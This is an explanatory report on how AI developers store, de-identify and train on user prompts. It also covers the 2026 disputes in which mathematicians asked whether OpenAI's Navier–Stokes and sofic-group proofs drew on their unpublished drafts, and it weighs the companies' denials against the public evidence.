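# Can AI developers show that they did not use confidential prompts and unpublished drafts?

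## What AI developers receive from users, and what "use" can mean

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and mathematical arguments in response to written requests. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly run them on servers they control. People use the models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and other companies' software, which sends requests through an interface called an API. Coding agents can open and edit files and run commands for the user. Users have to send the material they want help with to the developers' servers, and this material includes unpublished proofs, manuscripts, source code, contracts and business plans.

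The same companies train new models, partly on what users send them, and some also publish research. They therefore make data-use commitments, which are statements in a policy, contract or public post about what they will or will not do with what users enter. Whether an outsider can check such a commitment depends on where the material goes after it leaves the user's machine and on what counts as "use".

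### The path of one draft

A mathematician with a twelve-page draft of a proof can paste it into ChatGPT, or she can open the draft's folder in a coding agent and ask the agent to check lemma 4.

The agent runs on her laptop, but the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer still receives her text. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code transmits all prompts and model outputs. The prompts include any parts of her files that the agent has read. Claude Code encrypts this traffic, which protects it from eavesdroppers but not from the developer, whose servers must decrypt the text before a model can process it. If she runs the agent in the cloud instead, Anthropic copies her whole repository to a virtual machine that it manages. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* describes a similar choice between local and cloud tasks. By default, Claude Code also keeps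 unencrypted transcripts on the user's own disk for 30 days.

On the server, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model computes a reply. The system may save intermediate results to avoid repeating the work when the user asks another question. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that these caches last at most 24 hours.

Other copies last longer. Some are needed for a feature, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file, which stays on OpenAI's API until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its rules, normally for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automatic filters that score text for signs of misuse. Anthropic keeps Claude Code sessions from personal accounts for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if the user refuses.

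Some business customers can obtain zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer stores no prompts or outputs after answering a request. Exceptions can apply exactly where a researcher would want the protection. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the company's strongest recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which require 30 days of storage unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise.

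Automatic safety checks can affect how long a developer keeps a draft and what it uses the draft for. They probably won't flag a paper on fluid mechanics, but they may flag one on virology or computer security. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even under zero data retention. For personal accounts, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its safeguards team, whether or not the user has chosen to share chats for training.

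People may also read the draft. On its consumer services, OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors to open user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, fix faults, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. The company says it logs all such access.

The developer may then select conversations for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Training is still on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and off by default for business accounts and the API. The main opt-out does not change Codex's separate setting for material from the user's working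 environment. According to OpenAI's (2025) chart of its process, the company separates conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information before training on them. The resulting de-identified data no longer includes the mathematician's name but still contains lemma 4.

Deleting a chat only partly prevents its use. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for those it has already de-identified and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. The legal exception can cover a great deal of data. In 2025, during its litigation with The New York Times, OpenAI reported that a court order forced it to retain consumer chats and API content that it would otherwise have erased. Deleting a chat also does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

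### What training does to a model

A model consists of code and a very large set of numbers, its parameters (also called weights). Training is the process that sets them. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the example is an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 0.2, and "right" is the word that came next in the training text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training software then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

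θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for how steeply the error changes with each parameter, and η for the step size. If "right" now gets a probability of 0.25, the error has fallen to about 1.39. The software repeats this process over a very large body of text.

Training on a draft therefore shifts a great many of the model's numbers slightly, and these shifts are mixed with those from every other text. OpenAI writes that its models keep no copies of what they train on. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but models can still reproduce training text. OpenAI's 2025 chart lists a separate step to stop models from repeating training data, which would have no purpose if they could not repeat it.

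Pre-training applies this procedure to a large amount of text, mostly public web pages and licensed collections. Fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller, chosen set, such as example conversations with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually group the later stages together as post-training. User material could enter at any of these stages. A user's draft might be text to predict, half of a sample conversation, or the source of a task such as "prove lemma 4", which a proof checker would score. The score can also come from the user's reaction. In March 2026, Cursor, a maker of coding software, described how it ran reinforcement learning on users' sessions and produced a new checkpoint every five hours.

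A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one moment of training. If a developer saved a checkpoint on 1 June, and the mathematician first typed her idea on 2 June, that checkpoint cannot have learned the idea from her. Dates are therefore strong evidence if outsiders can trust them and know which checkpoint was used, though a single project may use several. OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its announcement of a proof about the equations of fluid motion, that it had moved its AI agents to a further trained version of the model partway through the project.

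### Direct access, training use and indirect signals

Information from the draft can reach a developer's own research in three ways, and a denial of one of them leaves the others open.

Direct access occurs when a person or an AI agent at the developer opens or retrieves a particular user's material. For example, a support engineer might read the chat, or an internal research agent might search stored conversations for work on the same problem. A complete access log would record either event.

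Training use means that the material, or data made from it, enters the process that sets a model's parameters. No person has to read it. The definition includes data made from the material because developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. If a model turned the draft into fifty exercises, the exercises could contain the draft's central idea without any of its sentences.

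An indirect signal is information that a developer gets without reading the draft or training on it, such as a usage statistic or a rumour that somebody has solved a problem. Such a signal can be very useful to a company with thousands of agents, because it can help the company decide where to point them. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays an example from computer security. The Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy saw automated probes of a website about ten minutes after a software patch was posted for discussion.

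An invented example shows how the first two can differ. In March the mathematician pastes lemma 4 into a personal account with the training setting on. In April an automatic process strips out her name and adds the conversation, with a few million others, to a fine-tuning set. In July a researcher at the company gives the resulting model a bare statement of the problem, and the model tries her trick. No employee has opened her chat, and the model had no tool for searching stored conversations. "We did not look at your data" is therefore true, but "We did not train on your data" is false. If she had instead opted out and an abuse investigator had read the chat, only the statement about training would be true.

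OpenAI addressed an indirect signal, direct access and training use separately in its Navier–Stokes announcement. It said that a rumour had prompted its effort, that "no specific user data was accessed", and that it could not rule out, though it thought this unlikely, that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it made a stronger claim about training, telling The New York Times that Codex prompts from one of the mathematicians over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes that statement. Nobody has shown that either mathematician's data played any part.

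Some uses don't fit neatly into these categories. When API customers agree to share data, OpenAI uses it to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and inform training. Suppose a developer only tests eight checkpoints on users' problems and keeps the best one. It hasn't adjusted any parameters to fit the users' text, but the text has helped determine which parameters it keeps. The choice alone can pass on at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, far too little to convey a proof. That limit no longer applies if staff then study the failures and write new training material to fix them. Whether a commitment "not to train" covers these uses depends on its wording.

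### Who bears the harm

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) asked what developers mean when they say that data helps "improve model performance", and gave three cases: an API key (a kind of password) accidentally included in a coding session, a company's plans for new directions, and a partial solution to a famous problem. The cases differ in how much must leak to cause harm. A stranger can use the key only if it is reproduced exactly. A competitor needs only the gist of the plans. For the partial solution, a hint at the right method may be enough, and removing the author's name does not prevent that.

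Researchers can lose priority, the credit for being first, which no later correction fully restores. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the question as whether researchers can safely take unpublished discoveries to these tools at all. Companies risk their trade secrets, which the law generally protects only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so pasting one into a prompt can itself weaken that protection. ForkLog reported that Samsung banned conversational AI from its corporate devices and networks in 2023, after reports that employees had disclosed secret information to ChatGPT at least three times. Novelists may see their plot or style appear elsewhere before their book is published.

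Lawyers and peer reviewers raise a harder problem because they upload material that belongs to other people. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to summarise a submitted manuscript gives it to the developer, though the manuscript's author has no account there and may never learn of the upload. The reviewer's privacy settings then determine what happens to the manuscript.

### Why a negative is hard to establish

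One good piece of evidence, such as an entry in an access log or the text itself in a training file, would prove that a developer used the draft. To prove that the developer did not use it, someone has to examine every place a copy could have gone, including data that models generated from it, and be satisfied that the list of places is complete.

The mathematician can examine almost none of them. She has her transcript, its dates and perhaps a screenshot of her settings. The developer has the access logs, the training sets and the records of how it assembled them, the dated checkpoints, and its own researchers' prompts. She can switch off a training setting but cannot audit it, as Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) observed in its report on another mathematician's complaint. The published documents are of limited help. King and colleagues found that OpenAI alone spread its rules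 for chat data over at least six policies, and that the six companies' policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices.

Good privacy practices make it harder for a developer to show that it did not use a draft. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, it cannot use them to settle a dispute that begins in the third month. Once it has separated conversations from user accounts, it can no longer look up what it took from a given user. It can search its training data for the draft's wording, but the search may miss a paraphrase. Even a developer that has done nothing wrong has reasons to keep these records private, because the training sets contain other people's conversations and their composition is a trade secret.

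## The 2026 disputes over mathematicians' unpublished work

In August and September 2026, mathematicians asked OpenAI whether their private work with its products had helped its models prove famous theorems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee collaborating with him in a personal capacity, had put their drafts on the equations of fluid motion into Codex. Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had discussed his research with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied in a few sentences and published none of the relevant records, nearly all of which it held. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's models learned anything from this material, and neither Buckmaster nor Thom claims to have done so.

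### Forced and unforced flow

Part of the dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge concerns which version of a problem each side solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force, such as the push of a spoon. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. For both sets of equations, mathematicians wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time.

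The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the Navier–Stokes version. Its official formulation, by Charles Fefferman, contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. According to statements A and B, smooth motion always continues when no outside force acts. According to C and D, it can break down even under a smooth force. (A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, B and D one whose motion repeats periodically.)

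If a force is allowed, a mathematician can write down a flow that blows up and then calculate from the equation the force that would produce it. That force normally blows up too, so the hard part is choosing a flow whose enormous terms cancel almost exactly and leave a smooth force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years developing this approach, with rougher forces than the prize permits. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea of his own work.

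### From 15 August to 9 September

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had no agreement with either employer and that he paid for his group's AI tools, including a large bill to OpenAI, from his research funds. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly running Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and used the newer Astra only to write up and audit their arguments. Progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August they obtained blow-up with smooth forcing for the Euler equations, and on 22 August they verified the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

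OpenAI said in its announcement that it had been training the model behind its own proof since 28 August. By Buckmaster's account, the pair put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project, so the Euler material was on OpenAI's servers before that training began. The timing makes it possible that OpenAI trained the model on the drafts, but is not evidence that it did. OpenAI gave no cut-off date for the model's training data.

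On 1 September OpenAI heard the rumour that prompted its effort, and it started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that the rumour concerned Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. On 3 September Buckmaster, who had heard a version of the rumour from a colleague, emailed a mathematician at OpenAI. He said that the collaboration was private and that results would follow shortly, but he did not name the equations. The mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. By then OpenAI's agents had been running for about two days.

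They reached a Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September. On Sunday Buckmaster spoke twice with people at OpenAI, including the researcher Sébastien Bubeck, and learned that the company had a proof of forced blow-up. OpenAI says it contacted the pair because the rumour led it to believe that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It has not said when the rumour became that specific. Buckmaster published the Euler result on Monday, along with a statement about the calls, and OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

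The two accounts of how OpenAI found its proof agree more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Buckmaster says that people on the call first told him the model had simply received the problem statement. Their colleagues then corrected this, he says, telling him that a whole team had been involved, that it had tried easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt he was looking at. When he asked about the date of the first prompt, he eventually heard that OpenAI had sent it only a few days earlier, after receiving information about his work. In its announcement, OpenAI similarly says that its staff gave different statements of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success with Euler, and used Codex to pass the best findings between groups.

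The accounts conflict over credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, which Bubeck denies. Altman wrote that OpenAI had offered to let the pair publish first, and had found it difficult to offer an Anthropic employee the role it offered Buckmaster. When The Next Web covered these accounts, no independent process had tested them. They concern how OpenAI treated two competitors, so confirming them would not show what its model had learned.

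Buckmaster also asked on the call whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He says he heard that it "did not look up user data", and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. In the same statement, he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He had not yet seen OpenAI's proof. Many retellings included his unanswered question but omitted the disclaimer.

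### OpenAI's denial, clause by clause

OpenAI gave its written answer near the end of the announcement. In it, "the researchers and the agents" first deny that they saw any of the pair's work, "through any means", before publication. That wording would cover a forwarded email or a colleague's summary as well as a stored chat. But the denial covers only those who worked on the proof, not employees who review flagged chats or prepare training sets. The word "see" also describes training poorly. If a draft had slightly shifted a model's parameters, the model would not, in ordinary English, have seen the draft during the project.

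The next clause, which most news reports repeated, is "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". "Specific user data" appears to mean data still attached to a particular user, since OpenAI treats de-identified data separately in the following sentence. "Accessed" refers to direct access. "In order to solve this problem" limits the denial to access for that purpose, so the clause would still be true if an engineer had opened the sessions to repair a fault, though there is no sign that anybody did. A careful company would deny only what it had checked, but an evasive one would also word its denial narrowly, so the narrow wording alone is weak evidence of either care or evasion.

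OpenAI then wrote that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data "derived from their usage" had "helped improve our models". Willison noticed that the last phrase linked to the company's policy on user data, *How your data is used to improve model performance*. That policy is largely about training, so the natural reading is that OpenAI was conceding it might have used the data for training. "Derived from their usage" could cover both the drafts and material made from them, and "our models" includes more than the one model that found the proof.

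OpenAI did not explain why it thought this unlikely. It might have reasoned that two users' sessions are a tiny share of its data, or known something about their accounts. The type of account matters because OpenAI's training defaults depend on it. Neither OpenAI nor Buckmaster has said which type the pair used or what settings they had chosen, though these are among the few relevant facts the mathematicians could supply themselves. If the sessions were eligible for training, the question stays open, and if they were not, the answer depends on whether OpenAI's systems obeyed the setting.

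Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, added on X that the company, like other developers, uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex "in a holistic way". His remark does not show whether that data included these particular sessions, nor does it imply that OpenAI trains on the chats of people who have opted out.

OpenAI's stronger statement of 9 September, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes, covers Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" and explicitly includes their use in training. That period starts around 9 July, so it includes the most important weeks, those around the breakthrough of 15 August. If the statement is true, the ideas that completed the Euler proof could not have reached the model through Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

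The denial of 9 September leaves out the earlier months of a project that had lasted most of a year, Alpöge's prompts, and anything either man typed into ChatGPT. The denial and the caveat of 8 September can therefore both be true, if the caveat applies only to this remaining material. OpenAI may also have checked further between the two statements. A two-month limit would make sense if user data takes at least that long to get from collection into training, but the company did not give that explanation in the words quoted. On 9 September, the announcement still had the weaker wording that Willison had copied the night before.

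### What the mathematics suggests

OpenAI's other defence was that the proofs differ significantly and that the two sides had not proved the same theorem about Euler. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blow-up with an external force, while OpenAI's agents proved it without one. This difference is good evidence for OpenAI on Euler, because a system that had merely absorbed Buckmaster's drafts would more probably have produced the forced theorem. The unforced theorem is harder to prove, since nothing outside the fluid helps to create the breakdown, and Buckmaster described unforced Euler as something his methods might lead to. OpenAI reports that nearly 100 agents worked on its version for about 50 hours and that it then gave the result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the later proof has a documented starting point inside the company.

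The Navier–Stokes results are more similar. OpenAI proved statements C and D, the forced versions, and the pair had privately chosen the same approach. The pair also believed they had proved blow-up for a variant of the equations with weaker friction, though its Lean check was unfinished. Buckmaster says the word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, and he did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone.

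But OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to prove smoothness and to find a breakdown, so the model did not have to choose the path unprompted. C and D are also printed in the official problem. The method was public too. Scientific American reported that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the approach the AI used. The European Mathematical Society (2026) described OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that those two mathematicians and Fan Zheng had set out in papers that OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and about 10,000 of them worked at once in the group that found the proof. Two teams that start from the same papers may take the same route, so the similarity is weak evidence that one learned from the other.

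A match in steps that appear in none of those papers would be much stronger evidence, but finding one would require specialists to compare the proofs with the dated drafts. Even the broad comparison is contested, since Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different" and Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this.

OpenAI also says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used and, later, the proof. If the mathematicians could be confident that the set of prompts was complete, they could check whether anyone had passed their ideas to the agents, but not what the model had learned before the first prompt.

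### Andreas Thom and the one-line reply

Thom's case began earlier, with an OpenAI announcement on 1 August that Astra had settled ten open problems. One of them was whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. To make this exact, let d(σ, τ) be the fraction of n points that two shuffles σ and τ send to different places. For every finite set F of group elements and every ε > 0, there must be some n and an assignment of a shuffle φ(g) of n points to each element g, such that

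d(φ(g)φ(h), φ(gh)) < ε for all g and h in F, and d(φ(g), φ(h)) > 1 − ε whenever g and h are different elements of F.

The first condition makes the shuffles combine almost as the group elements do, and the second gives different elements clearly different shuffles. For about 27 years nobody had found a group that fails this test, until Astra constructed one.

Thom had published work with Gábor Kun on a possible way to do it using expanders, which are sparse but well-connected networks. He and a Dresden colleague had also spent months discussing the "expander matching problem" and extensions of that work with ChatGPT. Shortly after the announcement, he wrote to Bubeck and to Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes him asking whether the conversations had been "part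 of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". In the reply Thom published, Sellke wrote, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

In September, after reading OpenAI's caveat about Buckmaster and Alpöge, Thom returned to that sentence. He had asked about training and access separately, and he now thought the reply seemed to address only access. He called it "unjustifiably broad and materially misleading", and then dishonest. Thom says he switched off training on his conversations on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. He points out that the setting governs later use and does not cover conversations OpenAI had already selected. Sellke mentioned neither the setting nor any check of Thom's account in the reply.

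The published exchange is not enough to support the charge of dishonesty. Read in the ordinary way, the reply denies both things Thom asked about, and it may be true. The two cases involve different people, models and months. OpenAI could have had good grounds for a flat denial about Astra but not about the later model, for example if it had stopped collecting Astra's training data before Thom's conversations. Thom's complaint that OpenAI gave him no grounds for the denial is much harder to answer. The reply is one sentence, with no date, model name or description of any search, so he has nothing to check and cannot tell whether whoever wrote it had looked in the training data or assumed the answer.

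Thom also had a mathematical reason for suspicion. Most specialists favoured methods from quantum games, so he wondered how OpenAI's model had found the less popular approach and handled it in such detail. As with Navier–Stokes, published papers can account for the general route. According to Scientific American, Astra's key step combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019, the second of which Thom co-wrote. A system that can pursue many approaches at once also has less reason than a human researcher to neglect an unpopular one. Some details could still have come from an unpublished extension.

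Thom has not claimed to have proof, and he asked OpenAI to disclose the basis of its denial. Notebookcheck reported that the company had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September. The Verge presented a stronger demand, for proof of a negative, in its headline *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn't use their work*.

The table sets the mathematicians' questions beside the answers they received.

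| Question | OpenAI's answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buckmaster: did the model have access to the Codex sessions? | On the call: it did not look up user data. On 8 September: nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. | Access for another purpose, or by staff outside the project |
| Buckmaster: did the model train on the sessions? | On the call: no answer, by his account. On 8 September: unlikely, but not ruled out. On 9 September: impossible for his Codex prompts of the last two months. | His earlier prompts, Alpöge's prompts, and the grounds for the denial |
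| Thom: were his conversations in the training data? | "That did not happen." | Whether the reply covered training, and what OpenAI had checked |
| Thom: could the model reach them while it worked? | The same sentence | What OpenAI had checked |

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, posted the full text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). He explained that it came out of a week of discussions among the signatories, and that the matter was too urgent for wider consultation. The medallists argue that solving famous problems was always a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies damage mathematics when they pursue solutions as a benchmark. They also say that students and ideas need time to develop, and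 that a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have explained it, simplified it and taught it to others.

The medallists named no company and did not mention user data, but the timing of their statement made it easy to read as a verdict on the data disputes. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reported it as a sign of growing alarm a week after AI had resolved one of the field's biggest problems. The medallists came closest to the disputes when they complained that companies rush to announce solutions, without time to cite earlier work properly, which "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

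That complaint would stand even if OpenAI proved that no user's draft had reached its models. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, so no privacy setting protected it, but they could expect credit for it. The European Mathematical Society had made the same point the day before, when it wrote that OpenAI's solution "does not come out of a vacuum". Buckmaster and Thom were asking about the confidentiality of their unpublished work, and even a generous list of references would not answer that question.

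More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The site also published a dissent by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, with symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proof. He also argued that a community could learn to interpret a machine's proofs as it does very long human ones. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers explained on his blog why he had not signed.

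## How a user's text can shape a later model

OpenAI said that data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models. The likelihood depends on how a stored conversation comes to affect a model's parameters. The account must be eligible for training, and the user must not have opted out. Software then removes identifying details, the developer selects some conversations from a very large pool, and other software turns those into training examples.

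The early steps in how a user's text reaches a later model are fairly well documented, but there is hardly any documentation of the later steps. Much of the public detail comes from *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), a three-year inquiry by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, so they relied largely on its written answers, interviews with its staff and their own tests of ChatGPT as ordinary users.

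### Which conversations qualify

Anthropic, like OpenAI, excludes business and API accounts from training by default. For personal accounts, whether chats can be used for training depends on the date as well as the settings, because the rules change. King and colleagues note that until September 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed training on users' chats only if they had explicitly opted in.

Clicking a feedback button can make a user's text available for training even if the user has switched training off. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists material sent with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a ground for training separate from the user's general permission. Anthropic says that one click stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and it makes the same exception for business customers. A mathematician who has switched training off may therefore hand over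 her entire draft by clicking thumbs-down because the model got lemma 4 wrong.

An opt-out works only if the developer's software checks it before unlinking the conversation from the account. After that, the conversation can't be traced to the user, so a change of setting can't affect it. OpenAI promises that after an opt-out "new conversations will not be used to train our models", but makes no promise there about older ones. Anthropic goes further in *How long do you store my data*, which says the company also stops using stored chats in future training runs, though they stay in runs that have already begun and in finished models.

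A draft can also get through the filter when every setting works as designed. If one author opts out of training but a co-author pastes the same draft into an account with training on, the opt-out does not cover the co-author's copy. OpenAI says it does not train on temporary chats, but if a user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat under the account's normal settings.

### What de-identification removes

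Anthropic, like OpenAI, says that it detaches conversations from user accounts and filters the text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI used another company's filter. The Canadian regulators found that this filter removed only some kinds of personal information and could leave in sensitive material such as opinions. OpenAI has since built its own filter and told the regulators that, after some fine-tuning on part of a public benchmark, it caught 98–99% of the personal details in the benchmark and wrongly flagged 3–6% of the text instances. At 98%, a draft with fifty identifying details would still contain one of them on average after filtering.

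For an unpublished proof, those figures measure the wrong thing. Suppose the mathematician describes her idea to ChatGPT, and suppose the filter makes no mistakes. The training set would then receive something like this:

> I'm [NAME] at [UNIVERSITY], working with [NAME]. Lemma 4: if E′(t) ≤ a(t)E(t), then E can't blow up while ∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds stays finite. The trick is to multiply E by w(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds) instead of bounding it directly. Then (wE)′ ≤ 0, so wE never grows. Please keep this to yourself until our talk on [DATE].

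Here E might be the energy of a fluid and a(t) a limit on how fast it can grow. The argument is complete. Since (wE)′ = w(E′ − aE) is never positive, E(t) is at most E(0)/w(t). This trick is in many textbooks, but if it were new, the filter would have removed the details that link it to its inventor and left everything a rival needs. Her request for secrecy would also stay in the text, and the model would train on it like any other sentence.

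OpenAI told the regulators that when training text contains broader personal material, such as someone's opinions, the filter can remove the identifiers that tie it to a person. That is a reasonable way to protect someone who has confided a medical problem, since the harm comes from the link to a name. A researcher has nearly the opposite interest, because she wants her idea withheld and her name attached to it. The filter can work as intended and still leave her idea in the training text. In posts summarised in InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), Thom said that de-identification can remove a name but not the intellectual content of a mathematical idea.

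### From conversation to training example

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only a small subset of the conversations it collected. Its policy page doesn't state the fraction or how the conversations are chosen. If a developer picked one conversation in a thousand at random, the chance that at least one of a user's 200 sessions is included would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. But a developer may not choose at random. One that wants better mathematical reasoning has a reason to look for long, difficult sessions in which the user corrects the model, and research mathematicians produce many of these.

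The chosen conversation can then take several forms.

| Form | What the training software receives | What the model may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Text to predict | The session itself, token by token | The author's sentences, and perhaps the method |
| Example conversation | Lemma 4 as the question and the corrected proof as the ideal answer | A habit of answering such questions with the trick |
| Preference data | Two answers, with the one she accepted marked as better | A leaning towards answers that use the trick |
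| Graded task | "Prove lemma 4", with a program or model that scores each attempt | Whatever approach earns high scores |
| Synthetic text | Exercises that another model wrote from the session | The trick in new words and new settings |

OpenAI told the regulators that it used two of these methods for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human trainers wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate, and they ranked several answers to the same prompt so that training could favour the better ones. OpenAI also said that it used some users' conversations for fine-tuning and had told trainers to exclude personal information from them. It is much less clear how developers turn the sessions of today's coding agents into training tasks, although there are occasional accounts, such as Cursor's.

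Grading can convey the mathematician's idea to a model that never receives her text. If a proof checker does the scoring, the model learns that lemma 4 can be proved but gets no hint of how. If the grader instead follows a marking scheme drawn from her proof, with full marks for multiplying by a suitable weight, the scores favor her approach. Suppose the model tries a weight in one attempt out of 10,000. In 100,000 attempts, about ten would earn full marks, and training would make that approach more common. If the model never tried a weight, no attempt would earn marks for it, and the scores could not reinforce the approach.

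*The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that synthetic text can leak significant information about the real data behind it, even though no user wrote the text. The researchers planted unusual strings, called canaries, in a dataset and trained a model on it. They then had the model generate new text and tried to work out from that text alone which canaries had been in the dataset. They varied the number of copies of each canary to control how much leaked.

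In these experiments, stranger canaries were easier to detect by querying the model directly, but they influenced the synthetic text less. A model asked for ordinary prose is unlikely to produce a random string. A lemma in normal mathematical language is much closer to what a model writes when asked for exercises, so it may pass into synthetic text more easily. This is an inference, because the experiments tracked planted strings, not ideas.

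### Memorising a text and learning a method

When training changes the parameters, the draft can affect the model in two ways, either of which can happen without the other. The model has memorised lemma 4 if it continues the lemma in the author's words when given the first line, and it has learned the method if it uses a similar weight on a different inequality.

Developers' assurances mostly concern memorisation. When Willison asked someone at OpenAI whether a stranger might get back an API key he had accidentally exposed, the person said the company takes great pains to prevent such "regurgitation" but wouldn't describe how. Even if such a safeguard worked perfectly, the model could still learn the mathematician's trick.

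Memorisation is also the easier of the two to measure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. Some of the data were uniformly random and so had no patterns to learn, which meant that any information a model held about a particular random sequence had to be memorised. The amount a model stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity. After that, they memorised less of particular texts as they relied more on patterns shared across many texts.

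Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to six sizes of another model family, using random labels as the data, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier results of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure coming from a study of invented facts. These numbers are better treated as a rough scale than as a constant, and none comes from a frontier model.

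*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies a case closer to what happens when a developer fine-tunes a finished model. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. On one open model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, and the true capacity may be higher. On several smaller models, measured memorization was zero for the largest dataset, even though training had clearly had an effect. For one of these models, the average number of bits needed to encode a random sequence it had never seen fell from 1,068 to about 840. No training sequence fell below 704 bits, the point at which the measure starts counting memorization.

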